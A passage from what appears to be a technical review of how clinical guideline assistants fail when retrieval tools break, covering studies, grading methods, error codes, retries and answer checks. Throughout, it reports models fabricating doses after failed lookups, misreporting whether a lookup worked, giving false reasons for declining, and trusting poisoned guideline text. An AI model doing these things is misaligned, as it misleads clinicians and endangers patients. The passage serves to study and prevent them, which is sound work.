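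Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3.6-27B both used the tool properly in about 79% of tasks, but their mix of failures differed. Claude skipped the call in 15.6% of tasks and ignored the result in 4.4%, while Qwen skipped it in 19.9% and ignored the result in only 0.7%. The rate of ignored results also varied by subject. Soni reports on the conference poster that, by a rule-based count, the typical model ignored 12.2% of results in finance and 0.7% in cybersecurity. An engineer who searched a guideline assistant's log only for failed lookups would miss skipped calls, the most common failure in this study.

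### How far to trust the grader

All these figures depend on judging whether an answer is right and, if it isn't, what went wrong. Researchers increasingly use another model to make these judgments, and its reliability depends on the question and on the information it is given.

Comparing an answer with a known correct one is fairly easy. Lee and colleagues used o4-mini as the grader, checked 500 of its decisions by hand, and agreed with 97% of them. Judging behaviour is harder. Soni combined a fixed set of rules with two model judges, one of which was about six points stricter than the other on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 73.1% for proper tool use under the rules alone and 79.3% under the majority vote.

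Sethi and colleagues got good agreement on behaviour by giving their judge more evidence. It saw the question, the payload, the reply and a description of what the tool could do. On the items where that description covered the requested value, the judge and a human annotator agreed on 94.4% of labels. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects such a figure for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

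A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here κ was 0.89, slightly above the 0.877 that two humans had reached in an earlier round. But the sample had only 30 items, so a few different labels would have changed the result considerably.

Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, measured directly how much the evidence matters. The study began with correct runs by agents on simulated patient-record tasks and copied each one with a single error added, such as a dose ten times too high or a skipped laboratory check. Six open models then judged the originals and 416 faulty copies. The main measure, Δ, is how much more often a judge flagged the faulty copy than the original:

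Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of matching correct runs flagged

A judge that flags everything detects every error but has a Δ of zero. The table shows results for judges told to check each step.

| What the judge saw | Δ, final answer unchanged by the error | Δ, final answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's tool calls | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
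| Also the replies from the record system | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's written reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

Judges given only the final answer flagged more than half of the correct runs and could not tell them from the faulty ones. When a fault left the answer unchanged, even a better judge could not have told the runs apart, because the text was identical. Seeing the record system's replies helped most with errors that changed the answer, many of which were values that contradicted the record. A guideline assistant that states a dose the payload did not contain makes the same kind of error, so its grader needs the payload. Seeing the agent's reasoning made judges worse at catching misreported values, perhaps because a fluent explanation made the wrong number more believable.

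Fixed rules also miss errors. The benchmark's original grader accepted all 38 runs in which Ghafouri had deleted a required laboratory check. Together, the model judges and a stricter rule-based checker caught 97% of the added errors. However, these errors were artificial, and a checker will do best on the kinds of error its author anticipated.

### Scoring an honest failure report

An assistant might reply, "The guideline server did not respond, so I can't confirm the regimen." A conventional test would give this reply no marks because it has no dose. Under the scheme of Sethi and colleagues, it counts as an honest report if the payload supports its reason, so the grader has to compare that reason with the log. The statement about the server is true if the request timed out, but false if the server returned the 2019 edition.

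The grader also needs to know what the tool was for. Suppose an assistant connected only to adult guidelines refuses to answer a question about a newborn because its collection does not cover newborns. That reason is true even if the server is also down.

An answer from memory during an outage needs separate scores for whether the treatment is right and whether the reply is truthful about its source.

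"There is no recommendation" is a stronger claim than "I could not check", and it should require stronger evidence. *EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) builds this requirement into a test of agents that query hospital records. It pairs each question that can be answered from the records with a version that cannot, because one condition has been changed. An agent gets credit for the unanswerable version only if it returns no value and has found evidence of which condition the records fail to meet, so a refusal or a failed query alone earns no credit.

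In the paper's example, a user asks for the first insulin dose after a patient's potassium rose above 6.0 mmol/L. A careless agent reports the 10 units given at 09:00, but the high potassium result is from 10:00 and the patient received no insulin after that. The correct answer is that no such dose exists, which the agent can know only by checking both times.

On average, seven large models succeeded on 62.2% of the answerable questions and 37.9% of the unanswerable ones. Success on one kind did not reliably predict success on the other. Kimi-K2.5 beat DeepSeek-V3.2 on answerable questions (82.4% against 74.6%) but did much worse on unanswerable ones (37.1% against 53.5%). Pairing the two kinds of question also exposes an agent that refuses too readily, because its losses on the answerable questions would cancel its gains on the unanswerable ones.

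The database worked throughout, so these results concern absent evidence, not lost access. The scoring rule still applies to guidelines. An assistant should get credit for saying "this edition has no recommendation on zoliflodacin" only if it successfully searched the whole edition. If the search timed out, it can justifiably say only that it could not check. If it received the passage but reports that the lookup failed, the report is false and should count against it.

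### Testing with the database on and off

A hospital can combine these ideas into a release test that each new version of the assistant must pass before clinicians use it. The tester asks the assistant the same questions twice, once with the guideline database connected and once with it disconnected, and changes nothing else. To pass, the assistant must give correct answers that the retrieved text supports when the database is connected, and must report that the lookup failed when it is not.

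The test must be run with the database on and with it off. An assistant that always claims the server is down would do perfectly with the database off and fail every question with it on. One that answers every question from memory might do well with the database on, and only the test with it off would reveal the problem. If the tester wants to know how many correct answers are lost in an outage, the comparison should cover only questions the assistant answers correctly with access. Zhan and colleagues similarly limited their fault tests to tasks the agents had solved without faults.

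The questions should include recommendations that have changed recently, because the answer the assistant remembers then differs from the one in the guideline. Soni's tasks suggest a stricter test, in which the tester could change the ceftriaxone dose to a made-up 600 mg in a test copy that no clinician can reach. If the assistant answers 500 mg with the database on, it has not used the text, even if it cites it.

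Using the same questions also makes it easier to compare versions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old and new versions each answer 200 questions with the database off. Both report the failure honestly on 170 questions, only the old version does on 15, only the new version does on three, and neither does on 12. The rate of honest reports is 92.5% for the old version and 86.5% for the new one.

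McNemar's test, which Sethi and colleagues used to compare prompts, uses only the 18 questions on which the versions differ. If the new version were no worse, each of the 18 would be equally likely to favor either version. The chance of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3 is about 0.8%, so the decline is probably real. However, questions from the same guideline tend to succeed or fail together, so 200 questions provide less information than 200 independent ones would. Sethi and colleagues allowed for a similar problem in their overall error margins by resampling whole subject areas instead of single questions.

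Disconnecting the database tests only one kind of failure, usually one that produces a clear error message. The tester should repeat the disconnected half of the test with the lookup instead returning an empty list marked "ok", then a regimen cut off before doxycycline, then the outdated 2019 edition. If the software removes the edition's date before the model sees the text, a failure with that edition is the software's fault.

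If an assistant makes no dishonest reports in n independent trials, its true rate of dishonest reports could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 200 questions, that is 1.5%. Sethi and colleagues saw no dishonest replies in 172 signalled failures, so the true rate could be up to about 1.7%, or higher if replies within a subject area tend to be alike.

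## Making the failure visible to the model and the software

Models fabricate most often when a lookup fails but its reply is still marked "ok". The hospital's connecting software receives each reply before the model does, so it can check the reply and correct the mark. For example, if the stored CDC text is out of date, the software can send the model a failure message instead of the old dose.

Sethi and colleagues suggest this repair as future work but did not test it. The closest test is the payload experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, in which general-purpose agents fabricated less than half as often after an explicit refusal as after partial data. Correcting the signal should therefore reduce fabrication considerably, although some models will still invent an answer after a clear refusal.

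### Keeping "nothing found" apart from "could not search"

The software connecting the model to its guidelines should never turn a server error into an empty list. Rules for exchanging patient data already distinguish failed searches from empty ones. Canada Health Infoway's *HTTP Status Codes* requires an error code when a search "cannot be executed", not when it finds no matches. In an example from HL7, an organisation that writes health data standards, a search for an unknown patient returns a total of zero and a warning, coded "not-found", that nobody matches the record number. HL7's *Specialty Medication Enrollment* adds that a system unable to run a search must return the search text and a description of the problem. A guideline source could follow the same rules.

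An experiment by Li and colleagues suggests the harm that can result when a service does not make the distinction. Twelve general models worked on ordinary search tasks with live commercial services, and 94 of 192 runs ended with an empty result. In 41% of those runs the model told the user that no such records existed, and in 12% it invented a figure. One model answered from memory that 5 to 7 million engineers work at US companies. The model tried another search term first in only 11 runs, and none of those attempts found anything.

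A guideline lookup needs at least five codes:

| Code | When the software uses it | What the model may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| FOUND | The search ran and the text passed every check | The edition recommends this regimen |
| NOTHING_FOUND | The search covered the whole current edition and no passage matched | The search found no recommendation in this edition |
| COULD_NOT_SEARCH | The request timed out, the source refused it, or the index was down | Nothing about the guideline |
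| INCOMPLETE | Text is missing, hidden or damaged | Nothing about the missing part |
| OUTDATED | A newer edition exists | Nothing about current advice |

NOTHING_FOUND is only weak evidence that the guideline has no recommendation, since the query may have used the wrong term. A vector search will return this code only if the developers set a minimum score.

The source can prevent some wrong terms by listing the ones it accepts. Before Li and colleagues added such a list to one service's machine-readable description, the models chose an unrecognised term on all 88 attempts. Afterwards, they did so on none of 89. For guidelines, the list would give "gonococcal infection" as the term to search for.

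The error code should also come with a reason. In the same study, all 113 rejections from the validation software listed the faulty field and its accepted values, which gives a model enough information to correct the query. The vendors' own 14 rejections contained only "Invalid input: HTTP 400".

### Rewriting the reply from the 2019 index

The forgotten index returned status "ok" and the text "Ceftriaxone 250 mg IM once plus azithromycin 1 g orally". The table below shows that reply with more fields. Several of them come from Pan, who recommends them for search tools in general but does not report testing them.

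| Field | What it records | Value for this reply |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Whether the model may use the text | FAILED |
| Code | The kind of failure | OUTDATED |
| Reason | The cause, in one sentence | CDC replaced this regimen in December 2020 |
| Source searched | The collection, and which part of it | CDC guidelines, hospital's own copy, all sections |
| Query run | The query after any rewriting | "recommended regimen uncomplicated gonococcal infection urethra adults" |
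| Edition | The edition of the text found | 2015 |
| Latest revision | The date of the newest version known to the software | December 2020 |
| Index built | When someone last rebuilt the index | 2019 |
| Text complete | Whether the whole passage arrived | Yes |
| Hidden by permissions | Whether the source left anything out | No |
| Text | The passage itself | Withheld |

The software can fill in "Latest revision" only if someone keeps a list of current editions outside the index, because an index from 2019 has no record of a change made in 2020. If nobody maintains the list, the software can apply a cruder rule and fail any guideline whose edition no one has confirmed within, say, the past month.

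For "Hidden by permissions", Pan suggests a simple yes or no, which warns the model without revealing what the source withheld.

Pan also proposes that the software withhold any statement such as "there is no record" unless the search covered the right collection and the index was recent enough for the question. The software could apply the same rule to any statement that CDC has no recommendation.

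### Making the model declare the status

Some failures will get past the software, so it helps to have the model report whether the lookup worked. Sethi and colleagues added an instruction to their deployment-style prompt requiring the model to write one line before its answer, either "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED". The model had to choose FAILED whenever "the tool did not return a usable value for what was asked". The instruction listed errors, empty results, redaction marks, unreadable text and data of the wrong shape as examples.

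They compared it with two weaker instructions on the same 688 items, all with Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Prompt | Dishonest replies | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Base the answer on the tool's value | 97 | 14.10% |
| The same, plus an instruction to verify the reply | 45 | 6.54% |
| Instruction to verify, in place of the original one | 31 | 4.51% |
| The original, plus the status line | 6 | 0.87% |

With the status line, 92 replies changed from dishonest to honest and one changed the other way. The researchers chose this instruction from five candidates using half of the subject areas, then confirmed it on the other half, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to a lucky choice.

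All three added instructions direct the model to check what the tool returned. Sethi and colleagues think the status line works better because it gives the model a failed state to report instead of answering. Under the weaker instructions, the model had no approved alternative to answering. Removing the order to rely on the tool's value made no reliable difference, since the ranking of the two weaker instructions reversed under another test procedure.

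The explanation is plausible but not proven, because the winning instruction also lists most of the faults in the test, and some of the improvement may come from that list.

Dip and colleagues' results on record-counting tasks independently support the idea. Seven open models gave a wrong count in 70.1% of faulted runs when the software attached a warning to the suspect result. When the prompt also allowed the answer "cannot be determined", the rate fell to 18.2%. With the same permission but no warning, the rate was 73.3%, so the models needed both an acceptable way to decline and evidence of a fault.

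The status line also worked when Sethi and colleagues added it to the standard prompts of three agent frameworks:

| Framework | Dishonest rate before | With the status line |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI (eight held-out subject areas) | 28.29% | 6.09% |
| LlamaIndex | 13.41% | 3.56% |
| smolagents | 12.06% | 5.81% |

These reductions are large, but the remaining rates are four to seven times the 0.87% measured with the researchers' own prompt. A developer who adds the line to an existing assistant should measure that assistant's rate instead of assuming the best figure.

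### Using the status line as a detector

Because the line has a fixed form, software can find it with a text search and act before the clinician sees the answer. The judge model rated more than 99.6% of the replies that declared FAILED as honest. Among replies that left out the line, 45.8% to 49.1% contained a fabrication, so a missing line is a strong reason to stop the reply.

The line describes only the lookup, so the text below it can still be false. Sethi and colleagues saw replies with a correct FAILED line but a false reason for declining. An assistant could write FAILED and continue with "privacy rules prevent me from giving treatment recommendations", so the software should also compare the stated reason with the code from the lookup.

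The model can also declare OK wrongly. It probably will if the 2015 regimen reaches it without a date, because the text looks like a usable answer to the question.

The study also could not measure the rate of false alarms, because every payload in it was unusable. A model that always declared FAILED would have looked perfect. The comparison with the database on and off would identify such a model.

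Sethi and colleagues tested the status line only on Gemini 2.5 Flash. They gave their three other models a verification instruction, which reduced fabrication in all three, though the reduction was statistically significant in only two.

### What general instructions can and cannot do

Instructing agents to be honest helped only a little when Kaynar and colleagues tested it. They told their agents to report unavailable data and never to fabricate a value that no tool had supplied. Across all faulted runs, fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7%, and the share of correct answers hardly changed (45.6% to 44.9%).

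The benefit was largest where the agent could see an error. The rate of fabrication after a refused permission fell from 15% to 6%, and the rate after a refused login fell from 13% to 7%. The rate after partial data, where the agent saw no error, went from 38% to 40%.

Telling the agent to be careful ran into the same difficulty in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026). The study tested six general models in simulated environments such as a file system and a travel-booking service. The models treated 91.3% of explicit errors as a problem, but only 58.8% of plausible but wrong results, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60%. They also reported a problem after 26.8% of successful calls. Kraishan then told Claude Haiku 4.5, with and without extended reasoning, to check after every call whether the result was as expected. It noticed 59.6% of wrong results with this instruction, compared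 with 60.6% without it.

This seems to conflict with the benefit Sethi and colleagues found from asking for verification. The two studies used different models and measures, but the difference in faults probably explains much of the gap. A model that looks for "REDACTED" will find it, but a believable wrong number may show no sign of being wrong. A similar instruction might stop an assistant from passing on "Ceftriaxone REDACTED IM" but would do little about a 250 mg dose from an old edition.

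### Checks that have to be made in code

The model cannot determine whether text is complete or current from the text alone, but the software can check this if it has something to compare the text with.

To check that a guideline passage is complete, the software can store the passage's length when someone adds it to the index. If CDC's treatment box has 1,900 characters and only 1,400 arrive, the software marks the reply INCOMPLETE, even if the text stops at the end of the ceftriaxone sentence. This check has to run last, after the assistant has shortened the text to fit its own limit, or it will miss those cuts.

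A checksum, which is a short code calculated from the text, would catch a 500 that has become 800, while a check of length alone would miss it. Changing one character almost always changes the checksum. However, a checksum made from a copy that had already lost the word "plus" would match that damaged copy every time, so a person has to compare the text with the original before it enters the index.

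The edition check compares the date on the text with the list of current editions. The software also needs a content check, because a web server can send an error page or a withdrawal notice with a success code. For a treatment passage, this check can require the text to include a drug, a dose and a route. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, cite a production system in which a stored error page became the basis for a confident, fabricated analysis.

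Filters need a check of their own. Dip and colleagues found silent faults in 11 of 15 public research services, and three of the services ignored a filter whose value contained a typing error, such as a bad year or date. To catch this, the software sends extra queries and tests whether the counts add up:

N(current edition) + N(not current edition) = N(all editions)

Here N is the number of passages the source returns. If an index holds 300 current passages and 900 old ones, the total should be 1,200. A source that ignores the date filter returns 1,200 for both queries on the left, so their sum is 2,400 and the fault is visible. An index containing only the 2015 edition, wrongly labelled as current, would pass this test, so the software also needs the edition list.

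Developers can also have software work out the rules from good replies. Panthi and Abdelfattah did this for general-purpose agents, with rules such as "a price is always positive". The rules caught 79.6% of the hidden faults in one set of tasks and raised a false alarm on 1.39% of good results. At that rate, a hospital with 1,000 lookups a day would get about 14 false alarms daily. On fault types that the rules did not cover, detection fell to 46%.

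### Warning the model or withholding the text

When a check fails, the software can pass on the text with a warning or remove it. Dip and colleagues tested both approaches on the seven open models. Warnings alone barely helped, but when the software withheld failed counts and accepted only those that had passed the check, 1.7% of answers were wrong. With withholding, the three versions of GPT-5.6 got between 0.0% and 1.4% of answers wrong.

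When the bad count was rejected as a final answer but left visible, the GPT-5.6 models were still wrong in 31.5% to 36.1% of faulted runs. The payload should therefore omit the old ceftriaxone dose entirely, as the rewritten reply does.

Withholding mainly replaces wrong answers with no answer. In the faulted runs, correct answers also fell, from 16.4% to 2.4%. The checks also missed some faults. In tests of six new kinds of fault, run without a model, wrong results fell only from 61.1% to 24.5%.

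Withholding a regimen is easier to justify when the failed check is reliable, as when half of CDC's box is missing. A learned rule that sometimes flags good text is better suited to triggering a warning, which is how Dip and colleagues use such rules.

### Health checks on the index

The hospital can find many of these faults before a clinician asks anything. Every few minutes, the software sends the index a test query with a known answer. For example, it searches for the regimen for uncomplicated gonorrhoea and checks that the returned passages contain "500 mg" and "doxycycline". If either is missing, the software marks the index as failed, and every lookup returns COULD_NOT_SEARCH until someone investigates.

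Staff need to update the expected answer whenever CDC revises its advice. If they update the index but not the expected answer, the check fails on correct text, which is inconvenient but safe. If they update neither, the check passes on the old dose, so it cannot replace the edition list.

One test query is weak evidence about the rest of the collection. If a rebuild left out 30% of the guidelines at random, a query about a single guideline would still succeed 70% of the time, but ten queries about ten different guidelines would all succeed only about 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰). It also helps to run a query that should find nothing, such as one for an edition dated 1900. If passages come back, the source is ignoring the date filter.

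Health checks are best at catching faults that someone has already thought of. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) covers eight weeks of silent failures in a working agent system that had thousands of tests and hundreds of automatic checks. These prevented none of the new kinds of incident, though they stopped 87% of them from recurring. The best detector was a person reading the output. The paper also recommends testing each check by deliberately introducing a fault it should catch. For a guideline index, an engineer would load the 2015 edition into one test copy, delete the doxycycline line from another, and confirm that both set off the alarm.

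## Retrying, checking and switching to another source

Suppose the assistant looks up the regimen for the 70 kg man and the connecting software returns COULD_NOT_SEARCH. The clinician still needs a dose, and another source may have the same guideline. The software can look for it in a fixed sequence:

1. Identify the fault from the error code and the checks on the text.
2. If the fault may clear by itself, repeat the request, up to a set number of tries and a total time limit.
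3. If the source keeps failing, stop sending it requests for a while.
4. Try the next source on an approved list and run the same checks on its reply.
5. Before the clinician sees the answer, compare every drug, dose and duration in it with the text the source returned.
6. If no source supplies usable text in time, or the answer still fails the comparison after one revision, report the failure.

Most of the evidence for these steps comes from general tool-using agents, which researchers tested on one or two steps at a time. The largest clinical study used agents that work on patient records.

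### Identifying the fault

*Beyond Function Calling* (Tian, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve general models on 1,106 tasks with faulty tools. Every task could still be solved, for example by retrying or using a different tool. The best model, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite, solved 51.3%. After the first error, the models called the same tool again 44% to 76% of the time, depending on the model.

The researchers then took 200 of the tasks and let five models retry the ones they had failed. A short description of the fault raised accuracy by 25.5 to 35.5 percentage points, while ten extra rounds without the description raised it by only 3.5 to 11.5 points. GPT-5.4-Mini, for example, reached 84.0% with the description and 52.0% with the extra rounds.

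This is good evidence that software should tell the model what went wrong instead of letting it keep trying. However, the researchers knew each fault because they had created it, while a hospital's software can report only the faults its checks detect.

For a guideline lookup, the response to each fault could be:

| Fault | Repeat the request? | Next step if that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout, server error or too many requests | Yes, up to twice, after a pause | Another source |
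| Refused login or expired licence | No | Alert staff and try another source |
| Document missing from its listed address | No | Search once for its new address |
| Empty result | Only with a different search term | Return NOTHING_FOUND |
| Truncated or damaged text | Once, asking for the missing part | Another source |
| Outdated edition | No | Another source |

Kaynar and colleagues gave similar rules to a model that supervised their agents. They told it to allow one or two retries after a timeout, none after a refused login, and one after damaged or partial data.

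NOTHING_FOUND may be the correct result, so software that keeps trying other sources until it finds a dose will probably end up using a worse source.

### How many times to retry

If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is:

(1 − p)ⁿ

In the test environment that Kaynar and colleagues built, timeouts, network errors and locked databases cleared on half of all retries. Three retries would therefore all fail in 0.5³ = 12.5% of cases, and a fourth would lower this to 6.25%. These retries came after a failed first call, so an agent that retried three times made up to four calls in total.

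Retrying doesn't help if the licence has expired, because every request will fail. The extra requests delay the answer, and some services lock an account after repeated refusals.

In real outages, retries often don't fail independently. The OpenEvidence outages that Pingoru recorded lasted about 12 minutes on average, so three tries within a minute would usually all fall inside the same outage. Retrying is better suited to a dropped connection or a server that is busy for a few seconds.

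The time limit has to cover the pauses between tries as well as the tries themselves. If each try times out after 10 seconds, three failed tries with pauses of two and four seconds take 36 seconds before the model begins to write. With a 30-second timeout, they take 96 seconds. The software can save time by searching a local copy while it waits for the main source.

Only one part of the system should retry failed calls. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) notes that agent frameworks have their own retry features. For example, a plugin for Google's Agent Development Kit retries a failed tool up to three times. If the hospital's connecting software also tries each call three times, one question can produce 12 requests to a server that is already struggling.

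If the assistant also places orders, the service that receives them can accept an idempotency key, a code that lets it recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested whether models reuse the right key after a timeout in simulated software-engineering tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 39 of 40 decisions when the instructions labelled a second, unneeded key "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when they labelled it "Candidate recovery key". GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time.

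A guideline lookup doesn't need such a key, but if a label can change a model's decision this much, putting the retry rules in code is safer.

### When to stop calling a source

Agents tend to keep searching a source even when they recognize that it isn't helping. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents general-knowledge questions and replaced their search results with unrelated paragraphs. The models whose judgments were recorded called these results useless 97% to 100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents stopped searching and answered on at most 7% of questions. On the rest, they kept searching until they ran out of steps.

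Describing the stopping rule in the prompt helped only a little. Enforcing it in software, so that the agent had to answer after five useless results, worked better. Average success rose by 2.6 to 9.7 points for four open models and Claude Haiku 4.5 across sources that failed, recovered or worked throughout. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model that based its decision to stop partly on the evidence without help. The rule still raised its success with a failing source from 40% to 51%, on a sample of only 100 questions.

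A guideline assistant should have the same enforced stop, but it should then go to its next source. These agents instead had to answer from memory, which Zhang and colleagues point out can be out of date. The limit of five suited a test in which sources recovered after at most three failures, so a hospital would have to choose its own limit.

Unlike any single agent, the hospital's software handles every clinician's requests, so it can track failures across all of them. After, say, five failed lookups in a row from any users, it can skip the source for five minutes and then send one test query to see whether the source is back. Engineers call this a circuit breaker. If clinicians send 100 lookups an hour, a 12-minute outage affects about 20 lookups. With the breaker, only the first five or so would wait 36 seconds before the software tried another source, instead of all 20.

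The failure count should include timeouts, server errors and refused logins, but not empty results. If empty results counted, a few badly worded queries could cut the whole hospital off from a working guideline.

### Taking another route

A model might not use a second source even when it has one. Zhang and colleagues gave some of their agents a backup search that always worked, and described it as slower and more costly. Two Qwen3 models switched to it after the first useless result. Llama-3.1-8B had switched to it for only 17% of questions by its fourth action, and its success rate fell to 5%, from 50% when the main search worked.

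*When Tools Fail* (2026), a benchmark separate from the study by Kaynar and colleagues, gives examples of two opposite mistakes. One model abandoned a task without trying a second source of quotes, which another model used to finish it. In a task that had no way to recover, a model recognised that its data were permanently corrupted but carried on to the next tool.

Developers can train models to choose better between retrying a tool, switching to an equivalent one, and stopping when every route is blocked. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) did this in *BENCH2ROBUST*, an Amazon study that used customer-service tasks for a shop. They fixed the right choice for each task in advance, because a model that always retried could have scored well by luck if faults had come and gone at random.

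The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, by rewarding it for completed tasks. They also wrote recovery notes that the model could read while working. The notes listed which tools could replace which, gave rules such as checking the substitute's data, and showed how often tasks had recovered from each error. In the test, each call to an unblocked tool had a 40% chance of a fault, with up to five faults per task. The table gives the share of 402 new tasks that the model completed.

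| Version of Qwen3-4B | No faults | Faults, original tools | Faults, five extra tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| Original, with notes | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| Trained, without notes | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| Trained, with notes | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

Training helped, but the notes helped more and required no change to the model. Most of the notes' benefit came from the list of substitutes and the rules. In a separate comparison, these alone added 10.5 points, while the past recovery rates added 1.7. A hospital could write a one-page equivalent for its guideline assistant that lists the approved sources, the order in which to try them, and what to check in each reply.

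The notes did not help with every fault. When a tool returned a plausible but wrong value, success was 4.6 points lower with the notes than without them. The trained behaviour carried over only weakly to other kinds of task. Without notes for the new setting, it added 2.7 points on airline tasks and 1.5 on a general test of tool use. The researchers trained each model only once.

For guideline retrieval, the largest gap in this study is that it did not reward a model for stopping when a task was impossible. Existing benchmarks give credit only for completed tasks, so Chen and colleagues left impossible tasks out of the final scores. A model trained this way may be better at finding a second source but no better at reporting that none is available.

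### Which source to try next

A hospital has four main options when its usual guideline source is down.

| Alternative | What it gets around | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Dated local copy | A lost connection or a failed outside server | The copy may be out of date |
| Whole guideline in the prompt | A broken or poor search | Slow, and very long guidelines may not fit |
| Second clinical database | A failure at the first operator | It may share the same network, or hold different guidance |
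| Open web search | The loss of every approved source | Nobody has vetted the results |

A local copy is the most natural substitute because it contains the same text as the usual source. The risk that it is out of date depends on how often staff refresh it. If they refresh it once a month and each guideline changes every five years, the copy of a guideline is out of date for an average of half a month after each revision, or about 0.8% of the time. In a collection of 1,000 guidelines, about eight would be outdated at any moment. These would be the ones that had just changed, so the assistant should give the copy's date in its answer. The hospital must also check that its licence allows it to keep a local copy.

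If the text is available but the search index is broken, the software can put the whole guideline in the prompt. *The Selection Bottleneck Versus Attention Diffusion* (Issaoui, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) compared this with ordinary retrieval in a pilot study of 52 questions on a Canadian guideline for concussion in children. GPT-5.2 answered each question using either the full guideline or the three or five recommendations that best matched the question.

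| What GPT-5.2 received | Required recommendations it cited | Citations that belonged in the answer | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole guideline | 100% | 100% | 45 seconds |
| Three best matches | 36.0% | 100% | 25 seconds |
| Five best matches | 47.3% | 78.9% | 25 seconds |

A 20-second delay seems acceptable for finding the missing recommendations. The perfect score is less convincing than it looks, though, because the researchers had no independent list of correct recommendations. They reconstructed one from a chatbot's old answers and the corrections of two clinicians, who each reviewed different questions. If the old answers came from a version that read the whole guideline, the list would favour that method. The study also used a simple, untuned search, so a better one might have narrowed the gap.

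The method still requires the software to load the guideline text, so it does not help when that text is unavailable. Combined with a local copy of the guideline, the method would let the assistant work without the outside server or the index.

A second database is most useful if it fails at different times from the first. If each is down 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both are down together 0.01% of the time. But if half of each database's downtime comes from the hospital's own network, both are down about 0.5% of the time, so adding the second only halves the time without access.

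The two databases may also disagree, for example if one holds an American guideline and the other a British one. Models handle such conflicts badly. When Tian and colleagues gave twelve models incomplete or inconsistent evidence from several tools, the best model was right 46.0% of the time. The hospital should decide in advance which source takes priority, so that the model never has to merge two regimens.

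Open web search has the widest coverage, but how much it helps depends heavily on the model, as Bazerbachi and colleagues found with o3 and DeepSeek R1. It can also return an old edition of a guideline.

An unvetted source may carry altered guidance, and models often fail to detect it. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* (Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues, 2026), 21 models chose between an authentic guideline excerpt and an altered one for 500 patient cases. They picked the altered text in 40.6% of 10,500 choices, when guessing would have given 50%. When the altered text was labelled as outdated, they picked it only 11.9% of the time. The models had to pick one of the two and could not look anything up, so the 40.6% figure does not measure how often a full assistant would be misled. The result is still a good reason for people to approve sources before an outage instead of leaving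 the choice to the model during one.

On this evidence, the assistant should usually try a dated local copy first, then a second database. If the hospital allows web search at all, it can limit searches to the sites of named guideline publishers.

### Checking the answer against the text

Once a source has supplied usable text, the model can still misstate it. Kaynar and colleagues built a series of checks, or cascade, for their agents' final answers:

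- Software extracts the main values from the answer and rejects it if none of them appears in anything the tools returned.
- If the answer contains no value to check, the software asks the agent to restate its result.
- For sums, averages and counts, the software repeats the calculation from the data the agent retrieved. It does this before rejecting any value as unsupported, because a correct total may not appear in the data.
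- A second model checks whether the answer addresses a different question from the one in the task.

After a rejection, the agent received an explanation of what was wrong and could revise its answer once, so it could still give a correct answer after a mistaken rejection. The second model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also monitored the agent's steps after any visible error and could correct the agent up to five times.

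| Outcome in runs with a planned fault | No checks | Code checks, without the second model's check of the answer | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6% | 54.7% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated | 17.3% | 13.4% | 10.8% |
| Honest failure | 37.1% | 31.9% | 33.0% |

The full system reduced fabrication for all four agents. Correct answers rose by about 20 points or more for the two Llama models but fell by 5.7 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. Some of the improvement may come from Sonnet 4.6's advice during the task, since it was more capable than any of the agents.

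Using code for most of the checks appears to matter. In an early version, the researchers only asked a model whether each answer looked fabricated. Of the model's 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

Applied to guidelines, the first check would catch an invented ceftriaxone dose of 750 mg. It would also catch a correct dose of 500 mg that the model had recalled from memory after a failed lookup, so the assistant couldn't present it as CDC's text. But the rule needs to be stricter than the one Kaynar and colleagues used, which passes an answer if any of its main values matches. Under that rule, an answer with the right ceftriaxone dose and an invented doxycycline dose would pass. The software should check each dose together with its drug. Otherwise, an invented 800 mg dose of ceftriaxone would match the "800 mg" that CDC's page gives for cefixime.

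The checks did little to prevent fabrication when data was truncated. After partial results, the full system reduced fabrication only from 38.3% to 32.1%, and with the code checks alone it was 40.7%. One reason is that the supervising model stepped in only after a visible error. A truncated result looks like a success, so the model never acted in 224 of 324 such runs. The other reason is that the answer agreed with the incomplete data the agent had. For example, if an agent correctly adds up half the rows of a sales table, repeating the sum gives the same wrong total.

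An answer based on half of CDC's treatment box would pass the same way, and so would an answer giving the 250 mg dose from the 2015 edition. The checks for completeness and edition therefore have to run before the model reads the text.

### MedToolFault and MedGuard

Zhan and colleagues ran the most thorough clinical test of recovery. They used MedToolFault, their set of tasks with planned faults, and MedGuard, software that sits between an agent and its tools and tries to repair the faults. The whole study included 127,861 runs.

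The main test used 255 tasks on simulated patient records, 60 of which required the agent to change a record. The researchers introduced six classes of fault, and MedGuard had a response to each:

| Fault | What MedGuard does |
|---|---|
| The record system has renamed a search field | Looks up the current name and corrects the request |
| A temporary service error | Retries a limited number of times |
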